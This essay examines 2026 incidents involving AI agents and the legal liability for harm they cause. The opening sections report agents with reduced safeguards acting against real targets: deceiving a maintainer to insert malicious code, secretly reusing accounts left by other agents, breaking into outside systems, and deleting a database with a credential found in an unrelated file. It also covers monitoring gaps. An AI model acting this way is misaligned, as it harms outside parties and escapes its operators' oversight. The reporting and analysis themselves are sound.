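AISI's *Incident Report* describes a failure in July 2026 during a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models on simulated networks. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. With that access, agents in 10 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer into approving it. AISI has found no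 resulting real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. The other two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These proportions are weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions belonged to one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The reuse is also an early example of agents cooperating without their operators' knowledge, which was the report's main worry about collusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls a larger case that month a "warning shot". Agents under reduced safeguards had cooperated during testing and broken into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

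Several of the report's guardrails were missing from AISI's tests, and others limited the damage.

| Safeguard | What happened in AISI's tests |
|---|---|
| Limits on internet access | AISI left access open so that agents could download tools |
| Live monitoring | AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran |
| General security monitoring | It flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began |
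| Interruption | Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert |
| Human review | The project's maintainer caught the malicious code and refused it |
| Isolation from AISI's other systems | It held, and no agent tried to break out |

Staff could stop the agents quickly, but for three days nobody knew they needed to. The lack of live monitoring was therefore probably the most serious omission. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. That can't fully explain the misbehavior, since agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

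The report describes human review as a user checking their own agent. In this case the reviewer was a stranger, a maintainer whom the agent was trying to deceive. The review met the report's conditions for being effective, because the maintainer saw the code before it took effect, understood it and could reject it. But an organisation running an agent can't control how careful strangers are, and AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow.

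AISI's experience complicates the report's call for more realistic tests, because an open internet connection adds realism but also lets failures affect systems outside the test. The institute is now adding finer network controls and live monitoring that can block actions, and staff will have to justify internet access each time.

### Finding incidents that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't detected the activity, so without logs these incidents might never have been discovered.

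Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had only a 4% chance of finding any of the six. Logs on this scale are therefore of little use unless software searches all of them. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic didn't begin its review until 23 July, so deleting logs after 30 days would have destroyed some of the evidence. Test logs usually contain little about ordinary users, so developers can keep them for years with little loss of privacy. Keeping a personal assistant's logs that long would be much harder to defend.

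Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. But a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection open, so the models initially mistook real systems for part of the exercise. The company says that monitoring in real time and properly checking the connection beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The models had their usual safety training but not the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public versions. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. The oldest model identified its target as real and continued. Another considered that its target might be real, then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. The newest stopped when it concluded that the target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic says this may show improvement, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled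 comparison. Even if the improvement is real, the newest model still broke in, which fits the report's view that work on the model layer reduces bad behaviour but doesn't rule it out.

AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all reduced the usual safeguards, so their incidents are weak evidence about commercial products. They may be better evidence about downloadable models of similar ability, since people who run these models themselves can leave out the provider's filters.

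### Official standards and agents' identities

The main US effort on agent standards began in 2026. In January the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a request for evidence on agent security in the Federal Register (2026). *Agent Security RFI*, a response, warned that without mature security frameworks, adoption would either stall or continue unchecked until a serious breach forced a correction. NIST launched a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). In May, Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported that NIST planned to draft security guidance for agents by early autumn and finish it by 2027. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's and CAISI's initiatives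 are not binding, though their frameworks often influence regulators' expectations and purchasing standards.

In October, after the summer's breaches, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and NIST's centre published more concrete advice. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) gives ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. "Super Intelligence" has replaced "AI" in the centre's name. The federal government has adopted the term in place of artificial intelligence, as Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

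The practices include giving an agent only the access its task requires, restricting its network connections, monitoring it, keeping evidence and preparing to shut it down quickly. Most have a counterpart in CSET's report, but CSET's section on security is mainly about people who misuse data or hijack an agent, whereas the agencies tell developers to expect agents themselves to frequently find and exploit security weaknesses. The agencies' definition of a "control incident" also includes actions an agent takes without instruction that breach implicit limits, so AISI's case would qualify even though nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone.

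Work on agent identity is less advanced. In February, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still asking how a company might identify its agents and how agents differ from other software, in its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, told NIST that identity and access infrastructure was "still maturing". NIST then published blog posts by Fisher, *Back to the Future* (2026), in August and by Booth, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), in October.

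Delegated access is further along. An agent that logs in with its user's password can do anything the user can, and the service can't tell the two apart. With delegation, the service issues the agent a separate credential at the user's request. That credential might let the agent read a calendar but not delete entries, and the user can cancel it at any time. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system operating them, and considers existing methods of delegation adequate for many uses. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* covers harder cases, such as agents that delegate to other agents or act for several users, and consent fatigue, in which people receive so many requests for approval that they stop reading them. An agent that asks permission for everything could therefore get less real supervision than one that asks only before an irreversible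 step.

Identifiers also work only if agents present them. The agent in AISI's most serious case invented false identities, and a voluntary label wouldn't have prevented that. To keep such agents out, a service would have to require proof of identity from every visitor, including people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

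## Who does the report say could be liable when an agent causes harm?

Proof of identity can show a victim whose agent caused the harm, but it doesn't settle who is liable. Toner and colleagues expect courts to apply existing law to agents and adapt it where it fits badly. They don't name a single liable party. They start from the position of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that existing laws contain no exemption for AI. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has since refused to treat AI agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026).

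Most of the report's legal discussion concerns tort law, which lets people sue for compensation when someone wrongfully harms them. It describes three standards.

- *Negligence.* The defendant had a duty to take care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused an injury. A jury usually decides what was reasonable, but for doctors and lawyers the profession sets the bar.
- *Strict liability.* The defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. This applies mainly to abnormally dangerous activities, such as using explosives or keeping wild animals.
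- *Product liability.* A commercial seller pays if its product was defective when sold and the defect caused an injury. For manufacturing defects the rule is close to strict liability. For poor designs or inadequate warnings it is closer to negligence.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale and also co-wrote the CSET report, writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a victim can bring all three claims at once, but only negligence clearly applies to AI developers today. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts probably wouldn't impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if judges see AI as socially useful.

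### A supplier's lost records

Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to cut stock costs. One company built the agent on another company's model. The agent can log in to a supplier's ordering system. It finds records there that commit the shop to a minimum monthly order, and it wipes the supplier's records. The supplier spends $20,000 rebuilding them and loses $60,000 in sales.

Something similar has already happened by accident. In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 hit a login problem at PocketOS, a small software company. Brinsa recounts that the agent found a credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the company's main database. Unlike the supplier, PocketOS had chosen to use the agent.

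The supplier could bring a negligence claim against all three parties.

| Defendant | What the supplier would try to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shop owner | The owner gave the agent needless access or ignored a warning | An ordinary user may have had no reason to expect this |
| App developer | The agent could delete records without approval, and proper testing would have exposed the danger | The developer holds most of the evidence |
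| Model developer | It failed to test or monitor the model for destructive behaviour, and doing so would have prevented the loss | Another company chose the agent's tools and permissions |

Product liability could make the case against the app developer easier. Under California's standard jury instruction on design, the supplier would have to prove that the developer made or sold the product and that its design was a substantial factor in the harm. The developer would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. But a design claim fits a model developer poorly. As Ramakrishnan points out, developers discover a model's behaviour through training more than they design it, and the real failure may be in testing or in how staff monitored customers' use. A negligence claim lets the jury consider all of that conduct together.

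The supplier may not need to explain what happened inside the model. Anat Lior, a Drexel University law professor who co-wrote the CSET report, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the circumstances alone. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for negligence, under which a clear malfunction would be enough for a jury to consider whether the developer was careless. Wiping another firm's records would seem to be a clear malfunction. The agent's activity logs would still help the supplier show which defendant's mistake caused the harm.

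California's AB 316 also bars defendants from arguing that they aren't liable because the AI acted autonomously. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, reads the statute as rejecting the idea that autonomy breaks the chain of accountability. The supplier would still have to prove everything in the table, because AB 316 removes a defence without creating a new claim.

### Why financial loss is hard to recover

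Even a supplier that proves carelessness might lose, because negligence law generally doesn't compensate purely financial loss unless the parties have a contract or some other special relationship. In *Ultramares v. Touche*, a lender lost money after relying on a carelessly prepared audit report, and New York's highest court refused to make the accountants pay. Courts worry that liability for every financial consequence of a mistake would have no clear limit.

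A victim has a stronger claim for financial loss when it results from damage to the victim's property. The supplier would therefore argue that its records were property and that it lost $60,000 in sales because they were destroyed. A café that ran out of milk because the supplier missed a delivery would have a weaker claim, since the agent damaged nothing that belonged to the café. In a similar case, *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint*, a dry dock negligently damaged a steamboat's propeller, and a business with a contract to use the boat lost money. The US Supreme Court denied the business compensation.

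The difficulty would be greater if the agent had lied to the supplier to get a discount. Ramakrishnan discusses an almost identical case, where an agent defrauds someone to keep its user's online business profitable. A human fraudster would be liable for deceit, which is an intentional tort. The developer was only careless, and negligence law doesn't require it to take care to avoid causing this kind of loss. Ramakrishnan calls the result a "remedial black hole".

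The proposed solution is a new duty for developers to take reasonable care not to release agents whose actions would be intentional torts or crimes if a person took them. Ramakrishnan finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners*, a 2023 case in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee. The court stressed that the bank knew, or should have known, that this employee might commit fraud. Tests in which models deceive people could give AI developers similar warning.

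If the supplier has a contract with the shop, its simplest claim may be against the shop for breach of contract. The shop owner could then have to pay for a failure that the two companies behind the agent were better able to prevent.

### Is an agent like an employee?

Agency law might give the supplier another route. It covers situations where one person, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, with the principal's authority. The most familiar kind of principal is an employer, who is often vicariously liable for an employee's wrongs at work, meaning liable even if the employer did nothing wrong.

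Lior's 2020 paper, *AI Entities as AI Agents*, applies to AI the rule that employers are liable for their employees' actions. As Ramakrishnan describes the proposal, users and developers would be liable whenever a system did something that would be a tort if a person had done it. The supplier could then recover damages from the shop owner without showing that the owner was careless.

An employer isn't liable when an employee acts for a purpose wholly unrelated to the job. Wiping the records served the shop's goal of cutting costs, so it would probably count as part of the job. Ramakrishnan contrasts this with an agent that goes online to buy party supplies and defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange.

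Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2024) uses agency law and economics to identify problems with AI agents, such as knowing things the principal doesn't and using discretion in ways the principal wouldn't want. Kolt doubts that the usual solutions of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on software that makes decisions people can't interpret, at great speed and scale. For example, an AI agent doesn't need a salary or fear losing its job, so the threat of dismissal wouldn't motivate it as it might a careless shop clerk.

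A court could accept much of both Kolt's objection and Lior's proposal, because the objection is mainly about controlling agents and the proposal is mainly about compensating victims. But Kolt's point weakens the case for making the user pay. Employers' liability is easier to justify when the employer can supervise the work, and the companies that build an agent can often supervise it better than a shop owner can.

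Deborah DeMott rejects the comparison at a more basic level. DeMott was the sole reporter for the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US agency law. According to Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), DeMott regards an AI agent as a tool, because legal agency requires a consensual relationship between two persons and software isn't a person. DeMott would still borrow the idea of apparent authority, which protects outsiders who reasonably believe that an agent has permission to act. Mik doubts this is necessary, because customers dealing with a company's shopping bot may not think of the bot and the company as separate, and if the bot is a tool, its user can be liable anyway.

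That reasoning works better for what a company tells its customers than for accidents. A shop that uses a bot to quote prices can hardly deny responsibility for the quotes. But someone who uses a tool carefully usually isn't liable when it unexpectedly hurts a stranger, while even a careful employer is often liable for harm an employee causes. So whether the agent is treated as a tool or an employee could determine whether the supplier is liable.

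Ramakrishnan objects that vicarious liability directs attention to the model's conduct instead of the developer's. Suppose a model says a poisonous mushroom is edible because its developer connected it to an unreliable database. A court could find that the model behaved reasonably given the information it had, so the developer would not be vicariously liable, even though the developer may have been careless in choosing that database. This is a strong reason not to replace negligence with vicarious liability, but a weaker reason not to use both.

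### What courts have decided

Courts have held companies liable for their AI systems' output without treating the systems as legal agents. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for a policy its chatbot had invented, and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. According to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

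*Mobley v. Workday* applies agency law to a software vendor rather than to its software. A job applicant alleged that Workday's screening software discriminated against candidates. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers using its software. The ruling suggests that a company can take on legal duties by selling a system that does part of its customers' work, but it doesn't support treating the system itself as an employee.

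### Intentions, personhood and divided control

Some laws require proof of what a defendant knew or intended. Toner and colleagues warn that if courts decide AI has no mental states, users and developers might escape liability for what their agents do. Judges could instead attribute a state of mind to an agent, as they already do to corporations.

Attributing intent to an agent may be easier than it sounds. Ramakrishnan argues that an agent which pursues means to an end has an intention in the relevant legal sense, whether or not it is conscious. In the supplier's case, a written plan to delete the records would be good evidence of intent. Carelessness is harder to attribute because a court would need a standard for comparison, and an agent that can code, negotiate and manage stock has no obvious human counterpart.

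Agency law often treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows. DeMott suggests that applying this rule to AI could simplify lawsuits, but Mik cautions that the principal could then be deemed to know everything the AI knows. That would be harsh on, for example, a shop owner whose agent had read thousands of documents.

Legal personhood is a device that lawmakers can design for a purpose, as several workshop participants stressed, so an AI wouldn't have to resemble a person to have it. Corporations already do. But making the agent a legal person wouldn't help the supplier unless the agent had money or insurance. It could hurt the supplier if the companies behind the agent could then shift the blame to an agent with no money. A narrower proposal avoids part of this problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* describes making agents "legal actors" with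 duties but no rights, so that a court could say an agent broke the law. Ramakrishnan and Cullen O'Keefe, who both co-wrote the CSET report, helped develop the idea.

It may also be unclear who the principal is. Toner and colleagues say the user is the obvious choice in many cases, but less so when an agent does something very different from what the user wanted. One suggestion from the workshop was to recognise several principals, including the app and model developers, although their wishes may conflict. Axios reported that a user in Australia asked an agent to get a place in a full fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The user chose the goal, but the companies behind the agent had far more influence over whether it would break in to achieve it. Lior told Axios that leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility,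 and that firms that host or deploy models should share it when their choices contribute to the harm.

Under negligence law, a court can divide blame without identifying a principal, the person or company the agent was acting for. A company that is clearly not a principal can also be liable, such as a testing firm that missed an obvious danger.

### When promises become evidence

Juries often compare a defendant's conduct with what is usual in its industry. Toner and colleagues therefore think that voluntary safety commitments, such as those AI companies made at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, might gain indirect legal force. Ramakrishnan goes further and argues that these commitments can help justify a new duty of care, because governments may have held back from regulating partly because they relied on them.

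Some states have since made similar promises legal requirements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

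A victim's lawyer can compare what the company did with the specifics of its published framework. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act focus on very serious harm, so a framework written to comply with them may contain little about an agent that deletes a supplier's records. For ordinary harms, Calo notes that norms of reasonable AI safety are still emerging. If most companies let agents delete files without approval, that common practice could even help the defendant.

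### Insurance and the limits of lawsuits

Liability doesn't have to discourage innovation. In the report's example, credit card providers developed better security once they became liable for fraud, and fraud fell. Insurance could have a similar effect on agents, because it gives insurers a reason to assess the risk accurately and developers a reason to reduce it.

The comparison with payment cards works best for agents that make payments. Card fraud produces many similar losses, which companies can count and price, and the provider can block a suspicious transaction. But agents can fail in unfamiliar ways, which makes the losses harder to predict and price. Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* identifies foreseeability and causation as problems for insurers as well as courts.

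Toner and colleagues acknowledge that lawsuits have other limits. They mostly come after the harm, and many victims can't afford them. The supplier might spend more than its $80,000 loss on lawyers and technical experts. If an agent overcharged a million customers by $2 each, nobody would sue alone, though a class action might work. Public officials can sometimes act when victims don't sue, and more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the breach of Hugging Face.

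### Refinement or reform?

Toner and colleagues expected courts to need both creative uses of existing doctrine and some new legal concepts. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues for targeted refinements rather than an overhaul, because AI mostly resembles traditional products. Courts already face uncertain causation in medical malpractice cases, where nobody may know whether better treatment would have saved the patient. Herbosch would also classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. The supplier might then not have to prove carelessness if it could show that bad data caused the deletion and that the agent was a product.

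The European Union has already made a change of this kind in its revised product liability directive, which brings software under strict liability and eases the burden of proof for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The supplier would gain nothing from it, however, because the directive compensates only individuals and doesn't cover the loss of data used for professional purposes.

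Two recent articles say that larger gaps remain. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three changes to hold AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees gaps mainly in the liability of model developers. The supplier's case supports Rossini's point, because the model developer is the defendant furthest from the decisions that gave the agent its access.

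Weil's concern about catastrophe is harder to address through refinement. Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can't pay more than it has, so its expected liability is only $1 billion. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil presented a framework that combines strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages to address uninsurable risks.

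Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability could lead developers to withhold useful capabilities, because they would have to pay for all the harm their models cause without collecting all the benefits those models bring to society. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that it could also curtail open-source development and push AI companies into competing with their own customers.

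Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about how much tort law should do. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) rejects the view of Ramakrishnan and two co-authors that tort law should mainly fill gaps until regulation arrives. In a later article, Ramakrishnan adds that fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, because what they find may become evidence against them. Ramakrishnan calls for regulation that empowers government or independent experts to check that developers investigate properly. Mandatory incident reports and audits would help, since a company can't avoid them by choosing not to look for risks.

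*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules and that experts doubt current US law covers rogue agents. Members of Congress are drafting bills, and Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced AI. Without such a law, victims who sue must prove negligence, and those with purely financial losses may have no claim.
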